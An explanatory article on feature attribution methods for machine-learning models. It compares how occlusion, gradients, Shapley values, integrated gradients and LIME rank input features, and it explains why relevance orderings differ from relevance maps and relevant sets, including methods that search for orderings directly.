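# Ranking input features by relevance: what a feature ordering says about a model, and how orderings from different attribution methods are compared

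## How attribution methods score features

A machine-learning model is a function that takes in data and returns an output, usually a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog or a risk score for a loan applicant. The features are the separate components of the input, such as the pixels of the photograph, the words of a document or the columns of the applicant's record. A modern neural network puts these through so many layers of arithmetic that even someone who could read every number in it would struggle to explain why it classified a photograph as a dog. Feature attribution methods answer a narrow version of that question by taking a model and an input and giving each feature a score for its part in the output.

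Sorting features from highest to lowest score produces a relevance ordering, and many readers of an explanation use only this ordering. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the example of a scientist whose model predicts disease risk from a patient's genetic profile and who wants to know which genes to study next. She needs the top of the list, and it makes little difference to her whether the leading gene scored 0.31 or 0.44.

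A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why one applicant got a high risk score. A global explanation summarises the model over many inputs, and would tell a bank which columns matter most across all its applicants. Many global scores are averages of local ones, usually of their absolute values, so that a feature's positive and negative effects don't cancel out. Goldwasser and Hooker note that others measure how much worse the model predicts after someone shuffles a column or retrains the model without it. A feature's local and global ranks can easily differ. If a past bankruptcy settles the few applications that contain one and has no bearing on the rest, it would rank first for those few applicants and near the bottom for the model as a whole.

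### The methods that recur

The best-known attribution methods are local. The one that takes the least computation is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive. According to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), the 2013 paper already stated its task as ranking the pixels. The gradient can miss a feature's effect where the function is flat. For example, if an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

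That example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Their method starts from a reference input x′ (an all-black image, for instance), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

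The feature scores then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

Occlusion leaves one feature out, runs the model again and scores the feature by how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this to images by covering one part at a time. The cover is usually a grey square. Occlusion requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals.

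Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards through a neural network. It divides the output score among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each neuron's share in the same way, and so on back to the input, keeping the total the same at every layer. Because the scores depend on the network's internal structure, two networks that return identical outputs for every input can receive different scores, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a defect.

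*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near a given input with a simpler, interpretable one, typically linear. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits the simpler model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input. The coefficients of the linear model are the feature scores.

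SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Write N for the set of all n features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the group S are present. The score of feature i is

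$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature i adds to the output when it joins the group S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the features arrive one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore what a feature adds on average over all orders of arrival. As with integrated gradients, the scores sum to the difference between the full output and the output with no features present.

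Computing Shapley values exactly is infeasible for large inputs, because the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order would take 10,000 runs of the model. Software therefore estimates the values from random samples of orders or groups. As another shortcut, Lundberg and Lee derived weights for LIME's altered copies of the input that make its linear fit return the Shapley values.

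### What stands in for a missing feature

Leaving a feature out is usually difficult in practice, because a model with ten inputs must be given ten numbers and most models have no setting for "absent". A reference value has to fill the gap. It may be zero, a grey or blurred patch, the average over the data, random noise, or a value from another record. LIME on images usually fills a removed region with the average of the neighbouring pixels. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through the model's expected output when only some features are known, which in practice means filling in the rest from data and averaging the outputs. By their analysis, layer-wise relevance propagation also uses a reference implicitly, with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. Of the methods above, only the plain gradient uses no reference value.

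The choice of reference changes the scores, sometimes completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients give each feature ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, they give the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs between the reference and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. In a photograph, if the reference is a black image, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero because the factor (x − x′) is zero, even if the classifier depends heavily on that pixel.

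The reference can be chosen so that features a person cannot change score zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers someone who has been refused a bank loan and wants to know what to do about it. She cannot change her age, but if the reference has the same age, age scores zero and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to things she could change. However, somebody has to choose the reference, and the reader has to know what it was.

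Sundararajan and Najmi also show that how a method fills in a missing feature can matter more than the method's name. One version of SHAP replaces the missing feature with a fixed reference value, and another averages the model's output over the records in the data that match the known features. Both results are called Shapley values. The two researchers trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, and the trained model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The fixed-reference version gave the other seven features zero, but the averaging version gave them non-zero scores, since a feature the model ignores can still carry information about one it uses. These non-zero scores can seriously mislead someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, though someone who wants to know which facts about a patient help predict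 the model's output may prefer them.

### One function, two orderings

A function small enough to work out by hand shows how far the choice of method matters even when everyone agrees on the reference. Let

f(a, b, c) = 0.6a + bc

and take the input (1, 1, 1), where f = 1.6, with 0 as the reference value for every feature. It helps to think of three switches. Switch a adds 0.6 whatever the others are doing. Switches b and c add 1 if both are on and nothing otherwise.

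Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature is set to 0. For f = 0.6a + bc with all three inputs equal to 1, the output is 1.6. Setting a to 0 lowers it to 1, so a scores 0.6. Setting either b or c to 0 removes the product bc and lowers the output to 0.6, so b and c each score 1. The gradient gives the same scores at this input because the partial derivatives with respect to a, b and c are 0.6, c and b, and both b and c equal 1.

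To compute Shapley values, we turn the switches on one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and average what each switch adds to the output. Switch a always adds 0.6. Switch b adds 1 in the three orders where c is already on and 0 in the other three, so its average is 0.5, and the same holds for c. For integrated gradients, we raise all three switches together from 0 to 1. When they are a fraction α of the way, the slope with respect to b is c, which equals α. The average of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5, which is again b's score.

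| Method | a | b | c | Sum | Place of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | last |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | last |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | first |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | first |

Feature a is the least relevant according to occlusion and the gradient, and the most relevant according to Shapley values and integrated gradients. It is the only feature that all four methods score the same, but its rank changes because they treat the product bc differently. Occlusion assigns the full 1 to b and again to c, so its scores add up to more than the function ever returned. The Shapley value splits that 1 between b and c. The disagreement does not come from arithmetic errors or from an approximation that more computing time would improve, and orderings often disagree on real models too.

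The agreement within each pair depends partly on the choice of function. The gradient matches occlusion here because f changes at a constant rate as any one switch moves from 0 to 1. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that Shapley values with a fixed reference equal integrated gradients for any sum of smooth single-feature terms and simple products, such as 0.6a + bc. With more complicated interactions, the two methods can differ. If the function is 0.6a + bc² instead, the Shapley values for a, b and c stay at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, but integrated gradients give 0.6, ⅓ and ⅔, which ranks c first instead of a.

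LIME can order the features as Shapley values do or as occlusion does, depending on how it weights the settings. Suppose it fits a linear model to all eight on-off settings of the original three switches, with no penalty for complexity, and multiplies a setting's weight by a factor w for each switch that is off. The coefficient of a is then 0.6, and b and c each get 1/(1 + w). If w = 1, all settings count equally and the scores equal the Shapley values. As w shrinks towards 0, only the settings closest to the input count and the scores approach those of occlusion. Feature a drops from first place to last when w falls below ⅔, and few readers of a LIME explanation will know which value of w was used.

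The methods measure different things about the same function. Occlusion measures how much the output would fall if one feature were removed and the others stayed the same. This is useful to an engineer worried about a single failed sensor, and it ranks b and c highest. The gradient measures the effect of very small changes, and gives the same result here. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the output's rise from 0 to 1.6 among the features. Someone sharing out credit has good reason to rank a first, since b and c each have no effect without the other.

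The scores also depend on the reference value. Changing it from 0 to 0.5 for all three features, which would be natural if each switch were on in half of the data, changes the Shapley values to 0.3 for a and 0.375 each for b and c. Feature a now ranks last, although the method and the input are the same.

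## How an ordering differs from a relevance map and from a set of relevant features

For the function f = 0.6a + bc, with a reference value of 0, the Shapley values were 0.6 for a and 0.5 each for b and c. Sorting them gives the ordering a, b, c. The ordering alone doesn't show that b and c scored the same, that a scored only 0.1 higher, or that b and c together account for 1.0 of the output of 1.6. Other short explanations, such as a list of the relevant features, leave out different information.

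### Four forms of output

A relevance map for an input with n features is a list of n scores, one for each feature. The map is dense if most of the scores are above zero and sparse if few are. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, obtain sparse maps by requiring scores between 0 and 1 that add up to at most a chosen number k. This limits the total score rather than the number of nonzero scores. In one of their experiments, which used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a map that gave every pixel 0.12 would satisfy k = 100 without being sparse. In practice, the maps for an image of a six highlighted an area near the top, which distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight.

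A relevant set has no scores, only a yes or no for each feature. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, define it by what happens to the output when random values replace the features outside the set. Their measure is the distortion, the expected squared change in the output:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(y))^2\big]$$

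Here y agrees with x on the features in S and takes random values elsewhere. The 2019 paper also halves the result, which doesn't affect comparisons between sets. A set counts as relevant if its distortion is no higher than a chosen tolerance. The useful sets are the smallest ones, since the set of all features always has a distortion of zero.

A relevance ordering arranges all n features from most to least relevant, without scores. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orderings and only 1,024 possible subsets, so in that sense an ordering is much more specific than a set. However, an ordering does not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, as a set does.

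| Form | Content | Size of gaps | Sign | Ties | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense map | n scores, most above zero | yes | if the method gives signed scores | yes | no |
| Sparse map | n scores, few above zero | yes | if the method gives signed scores | yes | yes, at zero |
| Relevant set | yes or no for each feature | no | no | no | yes |
| Ordering | a position for each feature | no | no | no | no |

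Scores can be sorted into ranks, and ranks can be cut into a set, either at a threshold or by keeping a fixed number of features. Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006) point this out in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, which addresses the related problem of choosing a few useful columns from datasets with thousands. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) adds an intermediate form, a partial list that keeps the top features in order and drops the rest. None of these steps can be reversed, because the set {b, c} doesn't show which of the two ranked higher, and the ordering a, b, c fits infinitely many lists of scores.

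A sparse map gives a relevant set, the features that score above zero, but only part of an ordering, because it leaves the many features that score zero unordered. A set found by searching for low distortion may not be the top of any published ordering. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts methods that leave features out into a common framework, divides their outputs into scores and sets and describes the sets as "coarse attributions". It has no separate category for orderings, perhaps because most people get them by sorting scores.

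### What sorting throws away

The scores (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.005) produce the same ordering. In the first list, two features matter about equally and the third hardly at all, while in the second, one feature accounts for nearly all the relevance. A scientist deciding which genes to study next would probably follow up two genes in the first case and one in the second, but she can't determine from the ordering alone which case she is in.

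Signed scores cause more confusion because they can be sorted in two ways. Suppose a lender's model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay, and a method scores income +0.6, a missed payment −0.5 and length of employment +0.1. Sorting by signed value gives the order income, employment, missed payment, while sorting by absolute value gives income, missed payment, employment. The first order shows what raised the prediction most, and the second shows what affected it most in either direction. A reader who mistakes the first order for the second will think the missed payment mattered least, when it mattered almost as much as income. Global scores that average absolute values give the second kind of order.

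Some methods return negative scores and others never do, and Macdonald and colleagues (2019) warn that a fair comparison has to handle this difference carefully. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) add some of the sign information back after ranking. Their method searches directly for a good ranking of a sentence's L words and numbers them from L for the most important down to 1. It then subtracts the same whole number from every rank. For five words, subtracting 2 turns 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 into 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and marks the last word as counting against the prediction. They choose the number so that the signs agree as often as possible with those from occlusion, which show whether deleting a word lowers or raises the output. This works well only if the opposing words are at the bottom of the ranking. If a strongly opposing word ranks second, any shift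 that makes it negative also makes every word below it negative.

An ordering also loses exact ties. In f = 0.6a + bc, it has to put one of b and c ahead of the other, although the function treats them identically. Macdonald and colleagues (2019) break ties at random when they sort a map's scores, which is fair but can make long stretches of the ordering uninformative. If a sparse map of a 784-pixel image has 100 pixels above zero, the last 684 positions are in random order. Some definitions of rank let tied features share a place. Zhou and Shah define a feature's rank as the number of features that score no higher than it does, counting itself, so a has rank 3 and b and c both have rank 2.

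Finally, an ordering ranks every feature, including those the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model ignores seven of its ten features, and an ordering of all ten would include those seven without marking them. Turning an ordering into a set requires a cut-off, which the ordering does not provide. The methods in *Explaining by Removing* that return sets build the cut-off into the search. Some look for the smallest set that keeps the output above a given level, some look for the best set of a given size, and some apply a fixed penalty for each feature in the set, which determines the set's size.

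### Nested sets

The first k features of an ordering form its top-k set. The top-1 set lies inside the top-2 set, which lies inside the top-3 set, and so on. Anyone who offers an ordering as a guide to the best small sets of features is therefore assuming that a good set grows only by adding features and never by swapping one for another. The function f = 0.6a + bc at (1, 1, 1) shows that this can be false. With 0 as the fixed replacement for whatever is not kept, the distortions are:

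| Features kept | Output | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| b alone, or c alone | 0 | 2.56 |
| a and b, or a and c | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| b and c | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The best single feature to keep is a, but the best pair is b and c, which leaves a out. An ordering that starts with a is best at size one, but its distortion at size two is at least 1.00. An ordering that starts with b and c has a distortion of 0.36 at size two, but 2.56 at size one, the worst possible. Shapley values give the first kind of ordering and occlusion gives the second, so each is best at only one size. If both sizes count equally, starting with a is the better compromise, with an average distortion of 1.00 against 1.46. Relevant sets don't need a compromise, because each tolerance can have its own set. The smallest relevant set is {a} at a tolerance of 1.00 and {b, c} at 0.50.

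Nesting can also fail without a product like bc, even for a linear function. Let f = a + 3b − 3c, again at (1, 1, 1) with 0 as the replacement, so the full output is 1. Keeping only a returns 1, for a distortion of 0. The best pair is b and c, which cancel and return 0, for a distortion of 1. Keeping a with either of the others misses the output by 3, for a distortion of 9. This can't happen if all the terms of a linear function are positive, because keeping the largest terms is then best at every size.

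Nesting also depends on whether the aim is to keep or remove features. Some methods in *Explaining by Removing* look for a small set whose removal lowers the output as much as possible. In f = 0.6a + bc, removing b or c lowers the output more than removing a, and removing b and a together brings it to 0. The best sets therefore nest, and the ordering b, a, c is best at every size, but it puts b and c at opposite ends even though they are interchangeable.

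Statisticians met the same difficulty when choosing which measurements to use for classification. In 1974 Cover described an example by Toussaint with three yes-or-no measurements, in which the two that are worst individually make the best pair and the two that are best individually make the worst pair. In Cover's own example there are only two measurements to choose from, and the best pair is the less accurate one taken twice. These results concern predicting a class from data rather than explaining a finished model, but they rule out the same shortcut of building the best pair from the best single choice.

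None of this shows how often nesting fails badly in real models. The image experiments of Macdonald and colleagues (2021) are mildly encouraging, because as k increased, the maps mostly gained pixels and kept the ones they had. For a photograph of a horse, parts of the head and front legs came first and more of the body followed. But a map optimised for one value of k did worse at other values than the maps optimised for those values. Ties may explain part of this, since a map optimised for a small k leaves most pixels at or near zero and gives little information about their order. The algorithm also finds only local optima, so nobody knows whether the best sets for those images nest.

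### Whether the size of a score matters

Macdonald and colleagues defend reporting only the order by saying that exact scores are "often not individually meaningful". They argue that knowing one pixel scored 0.4 doesn't help anyone, and that people want to know whether it scored more or less than another pixel. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2022), the slides for a conference talk on the same work, shows scores of 0.75 and 0.15 from one method beside 0.35 and 0.00 from another. A viewer can't conclude from these numbers that 0.35 from the second method means less relevance than 0.75 from the first. Kalousis and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument about choosing columns, where methods also score on different scales and people mainly use the ranks anyway.

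Converting scores to ranks doesn't solve every problem of scale. Suppose a model uses an applicant's income and age, and someone sorts the two by gradient. Measuring income in thousands of euros instead of euros makes its gradient 1,000 times as large, which can easily move income from second place to first. The change in units affects how one method's scores for different features compare, so it also affects their order.

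Zhou and Shah list the lack of scores among the limitations of their own method. They concede that it can't distinguish a feature that is slightly more important than another from one that is much more important. Besides the fact that rankings are easier to search for, they offer three reasons for accepting this:

- Researchers have not studied well what the scores are good for beyond the ranking.
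- Many popular software packages display only the top few features by default.
- The popular tests of explanations rarely take scores into account.

The first of these fairly describes a gap in research, but the other two describe habits. All six tests Zhou and Shah consider return the same result for any two explanations with the same ranking, so they cannot show whether the scores contain useful information. Zhou and Shah add that if tests that use the scores become common, their method could be extended to produce scores without changing the ranking.

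The case for keeping the scores is strongest for Shapley values, because they sum to a difference in output and so have its units. Suppose a model puts one applicant's risk of default at 34%, against 10% with no features known, and the Shapley values divide the difference of 24 percentage points into 15 for missed payments, 8 for income and 1 for age. A bank could reasonably tell the applicant that her age hardly mattered, which it couldn't know just from age ranking third. Because the scores share units, a reader can also add them up for a group of features. In f = 0.6a + bc, a ranks first with a Shapley value of 0.6, but the values of b and c add up to 1.0, which a reader couldn't work out from the ranks.

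Both the scores and the ordering depend on the reference value. In f = 0.6a + bc, changing the reference from 0 to 0.5 moved a from first place to last.

Much of the disagreement over whether an ordering is enough comes from people having different methods in mind. In the sparse maps of Macdonald and colleagues, a score of 0.4 means that the algorithm evaluated the model on a mixture of 40% of the pixel's real value and 60% noise. The score is a setting in an optimisation, not an amount of output, so they have good reason to ignore its exact value. The case for ignoring exact values is much weaker for Shapley values and integrated gradients, where each score is a share of a known total. Before deciding whether an ordering is enough, it helps to know whether the scores behind it had units, because sorting such scores discards information that someone may need.

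### Reading a picture of an ordering

On images, people usually display an ordering by colouring each pixel according to its position. The result looks like an ordinary heat map, and it is easy to misread as one. One way to construct it is to average the top-k sets for every k from 1 to n − 1, counting a pixel as 1 when it is in the set and 0 when it isn't. The pixel in position j belongs to n − j of these sets, so its value is

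$$\frac{n-j}{n-1}$$

The first pixel gets 1, the last gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them, so the amount of each colour in the picture is fixed in advance. In a 784-pixel image, the brightest tenth always contains 78 pixels. If the model used only 20 pixels, 58 of those 78 would be irrelevant, and the rest of the image would still show a smooth fade. A relevance map that scored only those 20 pixels above zero would show 20 coloured pixels on a blank background.

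A viewer of such a picture can safely tell which of two pixels ranks higher, and can find the top-50 set by picking out the 50 brightest pixels. She can't conclude that a pixel twice as bright is twice as relevant, or that a wide bright region means the model relied on a wide region.

Macdonald and colleagues use a separate colour scale to prevent this confusion. Their relevance maps show positive scores in red and negative scores in blue, while their pictures of orderings run from blue for the least relevant pixels to yellow for the most relevant. They explain the difference in the captions, which is necessary because blue means evidence against the prediction in a relevance map but only a late position in an ordering. The pictures of orderings don't show pure ranks, because the algorithms average over several maps or mix several orderings. The values may therefore be unevenly spaced, and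 some pixels tie.

One user study gives some reason to worry that people may read the shades of a rank picture as amounts. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people an explanation of an image as a two-valued mask, contour lines or a heat map, and asked whether the highlighted area matched an object in the image. The type of display significantly affected the answers, which suggests that people use the extra detail in contours and heat maps. This evidence is indirect, because the participants judged a match and did not read off quantities.

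Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, came closer to asking about amounts. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from reviews, with every word coloured according to a randomly generated score, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colour gave the answer directly, but the word's length and the rank of its score within the sentence, among other factors, also influenced the ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. So people who can see the amounts also respond to the ranks. There appears to be no published study of the reverse case, in which people see only a ranked list and guess how large the differences are.

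## Computing an ordering directly instead of sorting scores

Most relevance orderings come from sorting scores that a method computed for some other reason. The alternative is to decide what a good ordering should achieve and then search for one that achieves it. Usually the aim is for the first k features alone to come close to reproducing the model's output, for every k. Even a small image has too many orderings to try them all, so every practical method takes a shortcut.

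### The smallest relevant set

One line of work began in 2019 with sets rather than orderings. Macdonald and colleagues named their approach rate-distortion explanations, after the theory of lossy compression. Suppose Alice has a photograph that a classifier labels "monkey", and she may send Bob only some of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest with random values and runs the classifier. Alice does best to send the pixels that mattered most for the label. The number of pixels she sends is the rate, and D(S) is the distortion. The task is to find the smallest set S that keeps the distortion within a tolerance ε:

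$$R(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The distortion is the squared gap between the original output and the average output over Bob's random fillings, plus the variance of the output across those fillings. A good set therefore has to keep both terms small.

No fast method can find the smallest relevant set in every case, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. Macdonald and colleagues show this for a simplified setting in which every feature is 0 or 1 and the model is a logical circuit that answers yes or no. A set counts as relevant if fixing its features and setting the rest by coin flips preserves the answer with at least a chosen probability δ. For any δ of at least ½ and below 1, deciding whether a relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for the problem class NP^PP, which means that a fast method for this problem would give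 a fast method for every problem in the class.

The name NP^PP reflects two difficulties. The first is that there are exponentially many sets to choose from, which is typical of hard search problems. The second is that even checking a single set is hard, whereas in most of those problems, such as fitting a timetable together, a proposed solution is easy to check. Checking a set here means working out what share of the exponentially many fillings preserve the answer. Random sampling estimates that share well, but it can't reliably determine whether a share very close to the required threshold meets it.

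Finding a set that is close to the smallest is also hard in general. Returning all d features is always valid and gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a factor of d^0.99. Their proof builds a function from a logical formula. If some assignment makes the formula true, a small set of features is enough to fix the function's output. Otherwise, every set that fixes it is very large. A method with that guarantee could distinguish the two cases and so decide whether the formula can be true, which is the standard example of a hard problem.

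These are worst-case results about functions designed to be difficult. Neural networks of moderate size can represent the same circuits, so the results rule out a method that is both fast and reliable for every network. They leave open how hard the problem is for a typical trained classifier.

Macdonald and colleagues respond by relaxing the problem. Each feature gets a score between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture of its real value and noise, and a penalty on the total score takes the place of the tolerance:

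$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^n} \; D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

The method then uses gradient descent to find a good list of scores. It approximates the values in each layer by a bell curve and passes only the curve's mean and variance to the next layer, which avoids running the network on thousands of random fillings.

The weight λ is awkward to choose because it has no simple relation to the number of features selected. We again use f = 0.6a + bc at (1, 1, 1) with 0 as the reference value, allow only scores of 0 and 1, and leave out the 2019 paper's factor of ½. The penalised problem then selects all three features if λ is below 0.36, b and c if it is between 0.36 and 0.64, only a if it is between 0.64 and 1.56, and no features if it is above 1.56. These thresholds would be different for another function or input, so a user who wants exactly two features has to find λ by trial and error.

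Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, extend the approach to audio, simulated radio maps of cities and other ways of describing an input, such as the frequencies in a sound. They stress that the method is meant to find a *set* of relevant features, not to estimate each one's contribution. This is a good reason not to read much into the order of the scores from a single run.

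They also worry that an image that is half monkey and half noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real photographs. They suggest using a second network to replace the noise with something plausible. In 2021 Macdonald and colleagues kept the noise, arguing that replacements adapted to the data can hide what a classifier relies on. If the second network can restore a monkey's ear from the rest of its head, the ear will seem unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. Both objections are reasonable, and each kind of replacement is open to at least one of them.

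### A fixed budget

The 2021 paper removes the need to tune λ. It fixes the total score at no more than k and minimises the distortion within that budget:

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^n} D(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le k$$

To solve this, Macdonald and colleagues use an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how quickly the distortion would fall if each feature's score rose slightly.
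2. Choose the k features with the steepest falls, and write down a target map that gives them 1 and everything else 0. Leave out any feature whose score wouldn't lower the distortion.
3. Move all the scores part of the way towards the target.

A weighted average of two maps that stay within the budget also stays within it, so the scores never need correcting. The moves get smaller as the algorithm proceeds. For handwritten digits, the maps stopped changing visibly after about 50 rounds.

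The algorithm finds a point where no small change to the scores lowers the distortion, which may not be the best point. For f = 0.6a + bc and a budget of 2, suppose every score starts at ⅔. The distortion falls fastest for b and c, so the algorithm moves towards {b, c}, the best pair. But if every score starts at 0, raising b or c alone has no effect because the other is 0. The algorithm then moves to {a} and stays there, with a distortion of 1.00 instead of the 0.36 for {b, c}.

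A map for one budget doesn't order the features well at other sizes, so Macdonald and colleagues also solve the problem for many budgets and average the maps. A feature that appears in most of the maps gets a high average and comes early in the ordering. For colour photographs with 150,528 input values, they used 15 budgets from 2,000 to 50,000. The largest budget covers about a third of the input, so the procedure doesn't directly optimise the order beyond that point.

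Averaging the maps for different budgets works well if each budget's best set contains the best sets for smaller budgets. For f = 0.6a + bc, the best set is {a} for a budget of 1 and {b, c} for a budget of 2, so averaging the two maps gives all three features ½ and leaves them unordered.

### Searching over whole orderings

Macdonald and colleagues also put the ordering itself into the optimisation. They represent it as a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. The rows stand for features and the columns for positions. With rows a, b and c, the ordering b, c, a is

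$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let p_k be a list of k ones followed by n − k zeros. Multiplying Π by p_k adds up the first k columns, which marks the top-k set. For the matrix above, Πp₂ = (0, 1, 1), so the top two features are b and c. The best ordering is the one with the lowest average distortion over all sizes:

$$\min_{\Pi} \; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D(\Pi p_k)$$

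The sum leaves out k = n because every ordering has zero distortion once all the features are in. For f = 0.6a + bc, only sizes 1 and 2 remain:

| Ordering | Distortion, k = 1 | Distortion, k = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or a, c, b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b, c, a or c, b, a | 2.56 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| b, a, c or c, a, b | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.78 |

The ordering b, a, c, which was the best at every size for *removing* features, comes last for keeping them.

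The result also depends on the reference value. Replacing each missing feature with the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1) gives an average distortion of 0.625 for the ordering (a, b, c), 0.58 for (b, c, a) and 0.74 for (b, a, c). The best ordering now starts with b and c.

With 784 pixels there are far too many permutation matrices to compare, so Macdonald and colleagues relax this problem as well. They allow any matrix of non-negative numbers in which each row and each column adds up to 1. These matrices are called doubly stochastic, and together they form the Birkhoff polytope, whose corners are the permutation matrices. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mixture of orderings. An entry of 0.5 in row b and column 2 means that orderings with b in second place make up half of the mixture's weight.

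A Frank-Wolfe step on these matrices resembles the step for a fixed budget, except that the target is now a complete ordering. Start with ⅓ in all nine entries for f = 0.6a + bc. The algorithm first estimates how quickly the average distortion would fall as more of each feature moves into each position:

| Feature | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.23 | 0.45 | 0 |
| b | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0 |
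| c | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0 |

First place has the largest numbers because a feature placed there is kept at both sizes. The algorithm then looks for the ordering with the largest total. Putting a first and b second gives 1.73, while any ordering that starts with b or c gives about 1.4. This is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs, and the Hungarian method from 1955 solves it exactly. The algorithm then moves the whole matrix part of the way towards the winning ordering, say a, b, c. At the next step, a, c, b has the largest total, because second place now has a larger share of b and lacks c.

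If this continues, the matrix approaches an equal mixture of the orderings a, b, c and a, c, b, the best solution to the relaxed problem. This mixture ranks a first and leaves b and c tied, as they should be. Its average distortion is 0.78, lower than the 1.00 of the best real ordering, because at size two it keeps half of b and half of c and so gets a quarter of their product. A real ordering must keep one whole and drop the other, so it gets none of the product. The relaxed optimum can therefore have lower distortion than any ordering a user could take from it.

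Macdonald and colleagues turn the mixture into an ordering by averaging Πp_k over all k, which gives each feature a value according to its average position. The method still has to sort these values, but they come from a search for a good order.

Memory use and running time rise steeply with the number of features. A matrix for a 784-pixel digit has about 615,000 entries. For the colour photographs it would have about 23 billion, or roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing the mixture as a short list of orderings would save much of that memory, but the Hungarian method would remain the bottleneck. Its running time grows with the cube of n, so each step would take about seven million times as long as for a digit. Macdonald and colleagues therefore computed these orderings only for the digits, where the method did best in their comparison, and used the average over budgets for the photographs.

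### Extending partial orderings

Zhou and Shah use beam search to order the words in a sentence from the top down. They start with every word as a possible first choice, keep the B best (B is the beam width), extend each of these with every remaining word, keep the B best again, and continue until all the words are in place. For a sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, a search with a beam width of 100 examines about 15,700 partial orderings, while there are about 10¹⁷ complete orderings.

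Beam search needs to score an ordering before it is finished, and Zhou and Shah's objective makes this possible. The objective is the average drop in the model's output as the top words are removed from the sentence one by one, minus the average gap from the original output that remains as the same words are added one by one to an empty sentence. Each average has one term for each k, which depends only on the top k words. Once the first five words are fixed, the first five terms of both averages are final.

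Some other tests don't have this property. For example, a test that correlates the ranks with the effects of deleting single words can't be computed until the ordering is complete. For such tests, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, which starts with a complete ordering and makes random swaps. The average distortion of Macdonald and colleagues is also a sum over top-k sets, so beam search would work for it.

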